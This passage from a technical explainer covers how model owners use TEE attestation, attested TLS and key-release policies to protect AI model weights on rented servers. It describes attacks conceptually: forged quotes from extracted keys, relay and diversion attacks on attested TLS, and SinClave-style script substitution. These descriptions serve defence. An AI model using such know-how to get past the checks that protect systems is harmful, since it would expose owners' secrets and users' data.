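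Intel's lists of patch levels and revoked keys currently expire 30 days after download. Until then, a verifier using an old copy can accept a machine that Intel has since marked as out of date. The verifier also needs a trustworthy clock to detect that its copy has expired.

The verifier's software needs patching too. In August, Intel (2026) disclosed a high-severity flaw in its verification library. The security company Enginsight describes a worse one in a different library, dcap-qvl. That library downloaded the data that identify Intel's genuine quoting enclave but never checked the signature on them. An attacker could substitute data describing their own quoting enclave, use that enclave to sign any claims, and pass verification even if the chips worked correctly. The maintainers fixed this in version 0.3.9.

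### Five quotes and one verdict each

The values in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones. A single hash represents both the launch measurement and the runtime registers. The verifier has just sent the nonce 5e09. Its policy requires measurement c3a7, debug mode off, and firmware version 7 or later. Five quotes arrive, each correctly signed by a genuine chip.

| Quote | Nonce | Measurement | Debug | Firmware | Verdict |
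|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5e09 | c3a7 | Off | 7 | Accept |
| B | 18d4 | c3a7 | Off | 7 | Reject, stale nonce |
| C | 5e09 | c3a7 | On | 7 | Reject, debug mode enabled |
| D | 5e09 | c3a7 | Off | 5 | Reject, old firmware |
| E | 5e09 | f06b | Off | 7 | Reject, unknown measurement |

Quote B was signed in response to yesterday's challenge. It was accurate then, but the host may since have shut down that virtual machine and started another. Quote C shows the right program running, but with memory that the host can access. Quote D also shows the right program, but the machine's firmware has published flaws that the host might use to break into the virtual machine.

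Quote E is harder to interpret. The engineers may have corrected a spelling mistake in a log message, or the administrator may have deleted the filter. Either change would produce an unrelated hash, so the verifier cannot determine from f06b how much has changed. It has to refuse until someone examines the new version and adds its hash to the list.

Quote A passes verification, but the nonce proves only that a chip signed the quote after the verifier sent its challenge. The verifier needs a further step to show that the program in the quote is also the one at the other end of the connection.

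### What a valid quote proves

The verifier may conclude from quote A that a genuine chip, at a known patch level, loaded the code with this hash into a protected domain with debug mode off. This is a strong claim about someone else's computer, but it covers less than the word "attested" tends to suggest.

The quote does not show that the code is correct. For that, the verifier still relies on the engineers who approved the hash.

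A valid quote also doesn't show that nobody has exploited the program since it started. Gramine describes attestation as confirming the "expected initial state". If a malformed prompt triggers a bug in the serving program and gives an attacker control of it, the measurements still describe what the machine loaded, and the attacker has no reason to add a new entry to the runtime registers. Asking for a fresh quote doesn't help, because it will contain a new nonce and the same hashes.

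Intel can update the TDX module to fix flaws while virtual machines keep running. The quote then shows the new version, although the virtual machine started under the old one and someone may have attacked it before the update. Intel's library has a separate result for this case that advises relaunching the virtual machine, and Intel tells the relying party to consider whether to replace any secrets.

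The quote also does not show where the machine is, so a verifier cannot tell from it whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or someone's garage. Location matters because current server chips offer little protection against a person with physical access. Quotes from one TDX server carry a constant identifier, so a verifier can recognise a machine it has seen before. To confirm the location, however, someone needs to inspect the machine and record its identity.

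### One extracted key can vouch for anything

The verifier's trust in the remote hardware depends entirely on the signature. An attacker who extracts the attestation key from one server can forge a quote on an ordinary laptop, with the approved measurement, debug mode off, the latest firmware version and whatever nonce the verifier has just sent. The signature is valid and every check passes, so the verifier releases the key to the weights to the attacker's laptop. An extracted PCK is at least as useful, because the attacker can use it to certify new attestation keys.

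The damage spreads well beyond the compromised server because most verifiers accept any chip that Intel or AMD has certified. An attacker can therefore buy a machine with the right kind of processor and work on it at leisure, without touching the model owner's rented server or any of the cloud company's equipment. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, report using software alone to extract the root secret behind AMD's versioned keys on third-generation EPYC processors, which lets an attacker forge attestation reports for any patch level.

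Chip makers can revoke a key's certificate once they know the key has leaked. But someone who extracts a key to steal weights has good reason to hide it, and the forged quotes look the same as real ones.

To limit the exposure, Birkholz and colleagues describe how a verifier can store the keys of particular machines it has reason to trust, such as those on its own premises, instead of trusting every device the manufacturer endorses. A key from a machine bought at auction would then be rejected. This seems worthwhile for a model owner with a few dozen known servers. It is much less convenient in a public cloud, where a customer's workload may run on a different machine at every launch, and it does not protect against a key extracted from a machine on the list.

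### Signature algorithms and their replacement

Today's attestation signatures are secure only if no attacker can calculate the signing key from the public key, which would require no access to the hardware. Intel signs TDX quotes with ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves, using the 256-bit curve P-256. The quote format reserves a value for the larger P-384 curve, but Intel's 2024 documentation marks it "currently not supported". AMD's chips sign their reports with ECDSA on P-384, and AMD's certificates higher in the chain use RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

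A sufficiently large quantum computer could break both methods. This would be worse than an extracted key, because someone who calculated the private key behind a manufacturer's root certificate could certify chips that do not exist. Revocation would not help much, because the manufacturer signs its revocation lists with the same kind of key.

The question became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether ECDSA or RSA is affected, and the announcement does not imply that anyone can forge a quote. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to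 resist quantum computers, in the first half of 2027.

The companies' statement said that their findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. One of those standards builds signatures entirely from hash functions, which belong to the same families that attestation uses. This suggests that the measurements are probably sound and that the doubt concerns the signatures on them.

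Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency also asked for "crypto-agility", the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports that the agency also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

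Some parts of an attestation system can switch to a new signature algorithm more easily than others. Intel's quoting enclave is software, and the quote has a field for the key type, so Intel could in principle ship a new enclave that uses a new algorithm. Every verifier and the certificates above the attestation key would also need updating. The code that checks the first piece of firmware at start-up is harder to change because manufacturers commonly fix it in the silicon. If that check relies on a broken signature algorithm, no later update can fully repair it.

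AMD and Intel have begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, though apparently not for attestation reports. AMD lists post-quantum support for its EPYC 9006 generation as "LMS only". LMS is a hash-based signature scheme in which each key can sign only a limited number of messages and the signer must never reuse a one-time key. That suits a manufacturer signing a few firmware releases a year far better than a chip signing reports on demand, so AMD probably means firmware. Intel (2026) claims to be the first processor maker with "Post-Quantum Ready Cryptography" in its platforms, a broad phrase that does not commit it to post-quantum signatures on attestation quotes. The cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle signed Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which supports a faster migration. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA did not sign it, though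 they may have plans of their own.

For the model owner, replacing the signatures is less urgent than replacing the encryption that protects the key to the weights on its way to the server. An attacker who learns to forge signatures can only deceive verifiers from then on. But a host can record the encrypted key exchange today and keep a copy of the encrypted weights. If someone breaks the key exchange method in five years, the host can recover the key and decrypt the weights, however carefully the model owner checked the quote.

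## Tying the evidence to the network connection

Once a quote passes verification, the model owner sends the key to the weights over an encrypted connection. But the quote alone does not show which machine is at the other end. Suppose the administrator runs two machines, one with the approved serving program inside a genuine TEE and one with no protection. If the unprotected machine answers the model owner's connection and passes on a fresh quote from the first, every check in the previous section succeeds, and the key goes to a machine whose memory the administrator can read.

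The usual remedy is attested TLS, which combines remote attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic. The program ties the quote to one connection by putting a value in the quote's user-data field, a technique called channel binding. How well this works depends on which value the program uses and when in the connection it produces the quote.

### Where a TLS connection gets its keys

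A TLS 1.3 connection opens with a handshake, which runs roughly as follows when only the server identifies itself.

1. The client sends a random nonce and a public value, gˣ, computed from a secret number x.
2. The server replies with its own public value, gʸ. Both sides can now compute the shared secret gˣʸ, which an eavesdropper cannot. They use it to derive keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake.
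3. The server sends a certificate containing its public key, and signs the messages so far with the matching private key. It then sends a "Finished" message, which confirms that both sides saw the same exchange.
4. Both sides derive the application keys from the shared secret and all the messages up to the server's Finished. These keys encrypt the actual data, such as a prompt or the key to the weights.

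Until step 3, the client does not know who it shares a secret with. After the handshake, either side can use an exporter, a function that derives an extra value from the connection's secrets. Both sides get the same value, and nobody without those secrets can compute it.

### Before, during or after the handshake

Sardar (2025) sorts attested TLS protocols by when attestation happens. In pre-handshake attestation, such as Intel's RA-TLS, the program creates a TLS key pair and requests a quote with a hash of the public key in the user-data field. It then puts the quote in its certificate. The quote predates the connection, so it cannot contain a nonce from the client, and the client may receive an old quote.

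In intra-handshake attestation, the client sends a nonce in its first message and the server returns the evidence during the handshake. The evidence's user-data field usually contains a hash of the nonce, the server's public key, or both.

Post-handshake attestation does not change the handshake. The client asks for evidence over the finished connection, and the program puts a value from the exporter in the user-data field. The proposal that Sardar and Reddy (2026) presented sends the evidence with an "exported authenticator", a second certificate and signature tied to the open connection. However, the connection opens before the client has checked the evidence, so the client's software has to hold back its secrets until the evidence passes.

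A fourth arrangement protects the secret instead of the connection. The program creates an encryption key pair inside the TEE and puts a hash of the public key in the quote's user-data field. The model owner uses that public key to encrypt the key that decrypts the model weights. Only the TEE has the private key, so it matters much less which machines carry the message. This suits a single delivery, but it doesn't protect the prompts that users send later over their own connections. Some systems deliver the server's TLS private key this way so that ordinary clients can connect without checking a quote, but anyone else who gets a copy of that key can pose as the TEE.

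### Diversion and relay

Two kinds of attack can defeat these protocols. In a diversion attack, someone on the network redirects the client to a different machine, and the client accepts that machine's evidence because it never checked whose machine it was. In a relay attack, the evidence comes from a genuine TEE, but the client's connection ends elsewhere, as with the administrator's two machines.

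*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar) reports diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS and on an early IETF draft for intra-handshake attestation. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) reports relay attacks on a version of intra-handshake attestation in which the diversion problem was already fixed, so the relay attacks are a separate weakness.

Both analyses used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for ways to break a stated property. It treats encryption and signatures as perfect and gives the attacker full control of the network. The relay model covers connections in which only the server identifies itself, and excludes those that start from a key the two sides already share. The property it tests is, in simplified form:

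client accepts evidence E on a connection with key k₁, and server produced E on a connection with key k₂ ⇒ k₁ = k₂

If the property fails, the client can accept evidence that belongs to someone else's connection. Sardar and colleagues tested the property for three secrets, each setting a stronger requirement than the last: the shared secret gˣʸ, the client's handshake key and the client's application key. The table combines their results with the products they name.

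| Value in the user-data field | Who uses it, according to the analysis | Tied to shared secret? | Tied to handshake key? | Tied to application key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta | No | No | No |
| Separate attestation nonce | None named | No | No | No |
| Server's public key | None named | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | No | No | No |
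| Early exporter, alone or with attestation nonce | None named | Yes | No | No |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | IETF draft, version 06 | Yes | No | No |
| The analysts' own proposal | None named | Yes | Yes | No |

The early exporter is a value that both sides can derive once the client has sent its first message. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) is a series of mailing-list posts. According to its March summary, every existing method failed even the weakest test, but in the later results the early exporter passes it.

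Only the application key protects the client's secret data, and no intra-handshake method ties the evidence to that key. This looks like a limit of the approach, because the application key depends on every message up to the server's Finished, and the evidence travels in one of those messages. The quote's user-data field therefore can't contain a value that depends on the whole exchange, since the quote would have to exist before the messages that determine its contents. Sardar and colleagues write, a little more cautiously, that such a binding "may not be possible" without further assumptions.

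An exporter value taken after the handshake avoids the circularity. Suppose an attacker's machine holds one connection to the client and another to a genuine TEE. The two connections have different secrets, so the exporter gives, say, 7b21 on the first and 40fe on the second. The program in the TEE puts 40fe in its quote, but the client expects 7b21 and rejects the evidence. The check works only if the approved program computes the value itself and never requests a quote over a value that somebody else supplies.

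### What an attacker needs before a relay works

Most of the products named in the relay findings fail only if an attacker already has a key that should never leave the TEE. If the user-data field contains a hash of the server's public key, the client can check that whoever signed the handshake holds the matching private key, so an attacker without that key cannot complete the handshake. A nonce alone does not provide this protection because it is not tied to any key.

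CVE-2026-33697 records a flaw in Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation inside confidential virtual machines. SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to the description, an attacker who extracts the temporary TLS private key can relay a session, because the evidence is bound to that key but not to the connection. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* reports that getting the key requires either physical access or an advanced attack that infers secrets from the processor's behaviour, such as a side-channel or transient-execution attack.

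Participants at the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March 2026 argued about how much the finding matters, given that it assumes a TEE that has already leaked a key. Ionuț Mihalcea, a co-author of a competing intra-handshake draft, asked why the analysis covered only a leak of the TLS key, when a different key might leak instead. Sardar answered that they had found the attack in the case where the TLS key leaks. He added that a key might leak only briefly, or through the system that delivers it to the server. Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems pointed out that TLS itself still provides some security after a private key leaks, because the temporary secrets x and y protect a connection even if someone later steals the server's long-term key.

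The objection seems strongest for keys that the program creates inside the TEE and uses for one connection, because an attacker who can read such a key in time can probably read the prompt or the weights too. The objection is much weaker for a key that lasts for months or that an outside service delivers, because one leak then lets the attacker impersonate the TEE repeatedly without accessing it again.

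*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) compares the score of 7.5 with lower scores for other attacks on TEEs, such as 5.9 for FABRICKED, and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because some serious physical attacks on the same list have no score, since chip makers treat them as out of scope.

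### How the implementers responded

Sardar and colleagues first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI acknowledged it publicly in February 2026, and its *TLS and TEEs* lists Cocos AI's own product among the vulnerable ones. The Confidential Computing Consortium's project declared its prototype vulnerable in July and archived it. The IETF draft behind the prototype was withdrawn a day later. Edgeless Systems published an advisory with a severity of 7.4 at the end of July. Privasys, another vendor, archived its intra-handshake code in September and moved to post-handshake attestation.

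More advisories followed, including two from Cocos AI in August with severity scores of 9.1. By early September, Sardar and colleagues had further reports under review and expected scores as high as 9.8.

Meta's Private Processing system, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs, is harder to assess. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed it without finding the relay problem, but according to Sardar, that review did not use formal methods. Sardar and colleagues list Meta as binding its evidence only to the client's TLS nonce, which would be among the weakest choices in the table.

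Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), in the version updated on October 20, 2026, describes a stronger design. The user-data field holds a hash of the server's public key and a hash of a bundle that includes the client's nonce. The program also creates a new key pair for each connection request, so a stolen key would soon be useless. Meta may have changed its design, but it seems more likely that the analysts' label was incomplete, since Meta calls its protocol RA-TLS, whose central idea is hashing the public key into the quote.

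Meta's description of the binding does not mention an exporter or any other value derived from the connection's secrets. Sardar's March post reports relay attacks on all the combinations tested, including a hash of the TLS nonce and the public key, assuming that the server's private key leaks. Based on Meta's published description, its clients are therefore protected against relay attacks only if the attacker lacks that key.

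### Where the standard stands

The IETF formed its SEAT working group in October 2025 to standardise attested TLS. The group's charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, limits the work to TLS 1.3 and the closely related DTLS 1.3. The protocol must provide fresh evidence for each connection, but it may not change the existing handshake messages or the way TLS derives keys. This appears to rule out the analysts' repair for intra-handshake attestation, because the repair changes the message that contains the server's signature.

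A standard would also replace some workarounds. TLS has no agreed place for an attestation nonce, so Cocos AI put it in the field for the server's name, and Contrast moved its nonce from that field to the one for choosing an application protocol.

Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) continue to develop the intra-handshake approach in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*. Sardar and colleagues say that the August version of this draft is still open to relay attacks because its binding value does not come directly from a shared secret. The draft now includes a post-handshake step for repeating attestation on a long connection. Sardar and colleagues argue that this step might stop relays but would also make the intra-handshake part unnecessary. They recommend post-handshake attestation alone, which they believe can tie evidence to the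 application key. Sardar co-authored the post-handshake proposal, so he has a stake in the outcome, but other IETF participants have reproduced the relay results.

The working group has not chosen between the two protocol proposals. At the March meeting, the chairs said that the group had to adopt a document on use cases before it could compare solutions. In late October, that document was still the only draft the group had adopted, according to the IETF's list. Both proposals, each revised in September, remained individual submissions. An attested TLS design that a company deploys today may therefore not match the eventual standard.

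### Why a policy should also name the machine

Channel binding shows that the machine at the other end of the connection produced the evidence, but not that the model owner meant to use that machine.

An attacker who has extracted the attestation key from a single chip can defeat even post-handshake attestation. The attacker answers the client's connection on an ordinary computer and can compute the correct exporter value because the connection ends there. The attacker then signs a forged quote containing that value, which also passes the binding check.

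If the policy also lists known machines, as Birkholz and colleagues suggest, the client would refuse such a quote from an unlisted chip. The client can also require a conventional certificate that names the operator, and tie the evidence to that certificate. Under SEAT's charter, attestation should accompany ordinary server authentication for a similar reason. Meta publishes authorised host identities and chip certificates in a log run by another company, so outsiders can see which machines Meta has approved.

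Naming one exact machine can make it easier to target a particular user. An operator that could choose which server handles a person's messages could send that person to the one server it had compromised. Meta therefore routes requests through an outside relay that hides the user's IP address. A list of approved machines works with this relay because the client only needs to confirm that its server is on the list.

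Machine identity also matters when a client repeats attestation on a long connection. At the March meeting, Jonathan Hoyland of Cloudflare noted that two exported authenticators on the same connection do not prove that both sets of evidence came from the same device. Sardar expected measurements taken while the program runs to provide that link, but two servers running identical software can report identical measurements, so comparing chip identities would be more direct.

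## Deciding what to trust and releasing keys on that decision

After the checks described so far, the model owner knows that a program with a certain hash is running in a TEE at the other end of the connection. The hash is 48 bytes that look random, so before the owner sends the key to the weights, someone has to establish which program the hash represents and whether to trust that program with the key.

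### From a hash to a program that someone has read

In the simplest arrangement, the engineers who read the source code also compile it, hash the result and add the hash to a list of reference values. This works for the model owner, but a user or an outside auditor has a harder task because compiling the same source code twice usually produces slightly different files. Compilers often record the time, folder names or the order in which they processed the files. An auditor who has both the source code and the server's hash may therefore be unable to tell whether the hash came from that code.

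In a reproducible build, the developers fix the compiler version, the libraries and the timestamps so that anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same file, byte for byte. An auditor can then read the code, compile it and compare the resulting file's hash with the one in the attestation quote.

Updates create another problem, since every new version has a new hash. Developers can sign each release, and a verifier can accept any program that carries their signature, so the policy doesn't have to change with every update. But whoever controls the signing key can also sign a build without the filter and install it on a single server. Every verifier would accept it, and probably nobody outside the company would know about it.

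A transparency log makes such a build visible. It is a public list whose operator may add entries but not remove them. Verifiers accept a measurement only with proof that it is on the list. A provider can still deploy a malicious build, but it has to publish the build's hash first, and researchers can then ask to see the program behind it. The log therefore deters malicious builds only if someone reads it and can obtain the programs.

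Many logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it, up to a single hash at the top. Anyone who has saved an earlier top hash can check that the operator has not altered or deleted an entry since. Meta uses a simpler log for WhatsApp, in which Cloudflare, an outside company, signs each entry with a timestamp and a number one higher than the last. A gap in the numbers would point to a hidden entry, but outsiders have to trust Cloudflare to show everyone the same list.

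### Releasing the key, step by step

Secure key release means giving a decryption key only to a TEE whose evidence satisfies a stated policy.

1. Wrap the key. The owner encrypts the weights with a random data key, then encrypts ("wraps") the data key with a second key that never leaves a key service. The wrapped key can sit on the rented server next to the weights, because nobody can open it without the key service.
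2. State the policy. The owner gives the key service the conditions for unwrapping.
3. Present evidence. After launch, the serving program sends the key service the wrapped key and a quote that contains the service's nonce and a hash of a public key created inside the TEE.
4. Decide. The key service checks the quote's signature and nonce, then compares the other fields with the policy.
5. Deliver. If every condition holds, the service unwraps the data key and encrypts it with the program's public key.

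A policy for the example, with invented values, could be this short:

```
Release the key to the model weights if
    measurement         is   c3a7
    firmware version    is   7 or later
    debug mode          is   off
    today's date        is   no later than 31 January 2027
Otherwise refuse.
```

The same server sends two requests, eight weeks apart.

| | 10 December 2026 | 4 February 2027 |
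|---|---|---|
| Measurement | c3a7 | c3a7 |
| Firmware version | 8 | 8 |
| Debug mode | Off | Off |
| Decision | Release | Refuse, approval expired |

Nothing on the server has changed between the two requests. The expiry date forces the engineers to review the program again, because somebody may have found a bug in its filter by February. The key service takes the date from its own clock, which the host cannot set. However, if the program launched in December is still running, it has the key in memory, so the refusal in February affects it only when it restarts.

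### Who decides, and when

The TPM has long had a rough form of key release. Its "seal" command encrypts data so that only the same chip can decrypt it, and only after the machine has started the same software. This suits a laptop but not a data centre, where operators move virtual machines between servers and upgrade hypervisors. After either change, the TPM would no longer decrypt the data.

Santos, Rodrigues and colleagues (2011), in *Excalibur*, proposed a more flexible kind of sealing, which they presented at a security conference the following year in *Policy-Sealed Data*. A customer encrypts data under a readable condition such as this one:

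service = "EC2" and vmm = "CloudVisor" and country = "DE"

A policy can allow only servers in Germany that run CloudVisor, a hypervisor designed to keep administrators out of virtual machines, to decrypt the data. A central server called the monitor attests each machine when it starts and translates the machine's hashes and TPM identity into attributes such as the country. It accepts a translation only if a certifier has vouched for it, and different certifiers can vouch for locations and software. The monitor then sends the machine a decryption key that contains the machine's attributes. Attribute-based encryption makes the policy part of the encrypted data, so a key with the wrong attributes can't decrypt it.

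After that, machines can seal and unseal data without contacting the monitor. Santos and colleagues estimated that one monitor could check 10,000 machines in about 15 seconds if they all restarted at once. Their threat model is milder than the one used for TEEs, since it covers a rogue administrator with remote access but assumes the cloud company is honest.

The Excalibur paper first considers a monitor that would evaluate the policy at every request, but rejects it as a bottleneck. Today's key brokers work in much the same way. This creates more traffic, but it lets a broker refuse a request it would previously have allowed, whereas a machine under Excalibur keeps its decryption key until it restarts.

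Patidar and colleagues run such a broker for their network of anonymously owned machines. The broker holds a separate disk key for each virtual machine and releases it once Intel's verification service has approved the quote and the measurements match. It also records the IP address of the first successful request and refuses later requests from any other address. This check is meant to stop an owner from moving the encrypted disk to a second computer, but an owner who controls the local network can give that computer the same address. Checking the chip's identifier would be harder to get around.

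Large cloud companies also offer to verify evidence and hold keys. Jegan, Cecchetti and Swift object in *Bellerophon* that customers of Microsoft's and Amazon's services must then trust the very company that the TEE was supposed to exclude. This is a serious problem for a model owner who distrusts the whole company, but a smaller one for an owner who mainly fears a rogue server administrator. The owner can run a separate key service instead, but must keep it secure and always available, and commercial software for this has hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

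Bellerophon removes the online decision altogether. The client encrypts the program in advance, secrets included, with a random key κ, and adds a small unencrypted loader. H is the hash of the loader and the encrypted program together. Leaving out an optional field, the client then computes:

authenticator = Encrypt(machine's public key, κ ∥ H)

The symbol ∥ means the two values are joined end to end. The host loads the package into an enclave, and the processor measures it. The loader passes the authenticator to a second enclave, which the chip maker has signed. That enclave decrypts the authenticator, compares H with the processor's measurement and returns κ only if they match. This check, which a remote verifier would normally make, happens on the server, so the client can be offline.

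Jegan and colleagues build the firmware condition into the machine's public key. They use hierarchical identity-based encryption, which lets a client calculate the public key from a description of the machine: its maker, firmware version, chip number and cloud company. The chip maker issues the matching private key only to a machine that fits the description, so a server with old firmware cannot open a package encrypted for a newer version.

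In Jegan and colleagues' tests with small programs, Bellerophon took 27 milliseconds to check and decrypt each one. Attestation with Intel's current method took 132 milliseconds plus eight trips across the network. The difference matters for a function that runs for a fraction of a second, but hardly at all for a model server that loads many gigabytes and then runs for days. Bellerophon needs chip makers to change how they issue keys, so a model owner cannot use it today.

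| | Excalibur | Online key broker | Bellerophon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be reachable? | The monitor, when a machine starts | The broker, at every key release | Nothing at launch |
| What enforces the policy? | The encryption itself | The broker's software | The encryption and an enclave on the server |
| How can the owner tighten the policy? | Seal the data again under a new policy | Change the broker's rules | Issue a new package with new secrets |

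### Taking permission back

None of these designs can recall a key after release. The owner can ask the approved program to delete its copy, and the program will do so if it behaves as its code suggests, but this doesn't help if an attacker has already extracted the key. Re-encrypting the weights with a new key doesn't help much either, because anyone who kept the old file and key can still read them. In practice, an owner can only limit how long each permission lasts and refuse the next one.

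If a key is used only for signing, the owner can avoid the problem by never releasing it. *WELES* (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) keeps the private key that identifies a virtual machine in a separate enclave. When the customer logs in, the virtual machine needs a signature from that enclave, which signs only while the virtual machine still satisfies the customer's policy. Withdrawn permission therefore takes effect at the next login. This method doesn't work for model weights, because the serving program has to compute with the decrypted weights.

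Repeated attestation limits how long a changed machine can stay in service. Patidar and colleagues require a new quote, with a new nonce, about every 72 minutes. The virtual machine puts the GPU's evidence in the quote's user-data field, so one signature covers both processors. If a check fails, the network stops sending work to the machine and moves its current tasks elsewhere. But the machine may have handled more than an hour of customers' work since it last passed, and the broker has already released its disk key.

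Meta withdraws approval from builds as well as from machines. It publishes a list of revoked builds every three hours, and the log operator's signature on each list is valid for 24 hours. A server has to include a valid list in its evidence, so a dishonest host could hide a revocation by presenting an old list, but for no more than a day. Approvals also expire, after weeks for the virtual machine's base image and after months for a model.

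Expiry dates don't protect anything if the host can turn back the clock. Meta's servers therefore use an AMD feature called Secure TSC, a counter of elapsed time that the hypervisor cannot influence. At start-up, the server fetches an authenticated timestamp over the network, then uses the counter to keep time from that point. Each phone also sends its own time, and the server uses the later of the phone's time and its own when it checks other servers.

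To detect old data, a program can use a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only go up. For example, to enforce a rule that bars a user after three violations, the serving program increments the counter at each violation and stores the new value with the user's record. Yesterday's disk might hold "1 violation, counter 116" and today's "3 violations, counter 118". If the host restores yesterday's disk, the program reads 116 from the disk and 118 from the hardware, and stops.

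Ozga and colleagues measured about 40 milliseconds per increment on a separate TPM chip and 32 milliseconds on an integrated one. The separate chip still ran at full speed after 85 million increments, but the integrated one slowed to one increment every five seconds after 7.3 million. Twenty-five increments a second is plenty for counting violations but too slow for recording every word a busy model produces.

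Bellerophon has a similar problem with its private keys, which machines replace at intervals so that a stolen key cannot open older packages. It stores them in a TPM, where the machine can permanently overwrite an old key. A dishonest provider can still disconnect a machine before it replaces its key, then attack the old key without a time limit. If the attack succeeds, it exposes the packages encrypted for that key's period.

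Meta's servers avoid rollback by storing nothing between requests, so the phone resends the conversation history with each one. A server like that could not enforce the three-violation rule on its own, because it keeps no record of earlier violations.

### Settings and scripts that load after launch

The policy in the example approves c3a7, the hash of the serving program. Suppose the filter gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and the program refuses any prompt that scores above a limit, which it reads from a settings file. If the administrator changes the limit from 0.8 to 2, the filter still runs but no prompt exceeds the limit. The measurement is still c3a7 because the hash does not cover the settings file.

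Gregor, Krahn and colleagues (2023), in *SinClave*, turned this gap into an attack that steals secrets. They started from the fact that an enclave containing a Python interpreter has the same measurement whichever script it runs. Against SCONE, the framework for running ordinary applications in enclaves, the attack goes like this:

1. The attacker starts the customer's approved enclave, but with the attacker's own script.
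2. The script obtains signed reports from the processor, with any user data that the attacker chooses.
3. A second program, outside any enclave, contacts the customer's verifier and poses as the application. It has the script put a hash of its own TLS key into a report.
4. The verifier finds a genuine chip, the approved measurement and a matching key, and sends the customer's secrets to the attacker.

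The two programs took fewer than 200 lines of code. The attack gets past channel binding because the approved enclave now signs values that somebody else supplies.

SGX-LKL, another framework, already had a defence. Its enclaves accept settings only once, and only from the holder of a key that the user names at launch. But the measurement does not cover that key, so the attacker could replace it.

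SinClave counters this attack by giving every launch its own measurement. The verifier issues a one-time token, and the host adds a page with that token and the verifier's identity before finalizing the enclave. The verifier knows the rest of the enclave, so it can calculate the expected hash. It accepts each token once, and the enclave takes its settings only from the verifier named on the page. Naming a different verifier changes the hash, and if the attacker keeps the real one, the enclave rejects the attacker's script. Gregor and colleagues measured slowdowns of 1.03% to 13.2% in real applications.

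They warn that confidential virtual machines have a similar gap for anything they load from the host after start-up. Meta's design hashes every security-critical file that arrives this way, requires a log entry for each, and includes the proofs in the evidence. A server has to restart before it can load another version of its application. Models come in a file format that can hold numbers but no code. The model owner in the example can solve the threshold problem more easily by putting the threshold inside the measured program.

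### Checking a program while it runs

WELES, a system by Ozga and colleagues, extends the checks beyond launch. It uses a Linux feature that hashes each program, library and settings file before the virtual machine loads it. The virtual machine has to report each hash to a software TPM running in an enclave. If a file is neither on the customer's list nor signed by an approved party, the prototype shuts the virtual machine down. WELES would catch the altered threshold as soon as the serving program tried to read it.

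WELES reduced performance by at most 6%. Opening a file smaller than one megabyte took up to 70 milliseconds the first time and less than 40 microseconds after that. However, WELES protects ordinary virtual machines, so the hypervisor stays in the trusted computing base. WELES checks the hypervisor's software and restricts what an administrator can install, which is weaker protection than encrypting memory so that the hypervisor cannot read it.

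WELES also cannot detect an attack that changes no files. In one common attack, a malformed input overflows a block of memory and overwrites the address the program should return to. The program then jumps between fragments of its own code in an order the attacker chooses. Every instruction comes from an approved file, so every hash is correct.

Control-flow attestation checks that a program runs its instructions in a permitted order. Before deployment, the verifier builds a graph showing which blocks of instructions can follow each block. A monitoring tool records the jumps the program makes, and the verifier checks that each one is in the graph. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extended this method from main processors to GPUs. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and recording each one separately would produce too many records to manage. One record is enough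 for each warp, a group of 32 threads, because the active threads in a warp all execute the same instruction.

WarpGuard also records each point where the main program starts a GPU program, called a kernel. The verifier has a list of the kernels and thread counts permitted at each point. Without this list, an attacker could replace the filter's kernel with another approved kernel that never flags anything, and both processors would still follow permitted paths.

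Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced a published attack that overwrites a return address on a GPU, and WarpGuard detected it. Recording every block made eight image-processing models 15.5 to 120 times slower, and recording only the start of each function made them 1.9 to 6.9 times slower. The researchers call these overheads moderate, which may be fair for the robots they have in mind but probably isn't for a company that rents GPUs by the hour.

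The method doesn't yet suit a hostile cloud either, because it trusts the operating system and the GPU driver. The prototype does not check the main processor's jumps, and a person has to compare the kernel launches with the permitted list. A hijacked kernel could also overwrite the records, which sit in GPU memory until the main processor collects them. For now, a model owner who fears this kind of attack would do better to use a small serving program with few bugs.

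### Meta's Private Processing

Private Processing combines most of these methods, with the roles reversed. WhatsApp users hold the secrets, their messages, and the server's operator must not be able to read them, so the user's phone acts as verifier and decides whether to release anything. When a user asks for a summary of unread messages, the exchange runs roughly as follows.

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it belongs to a genuine WhatsApp user but not which one.
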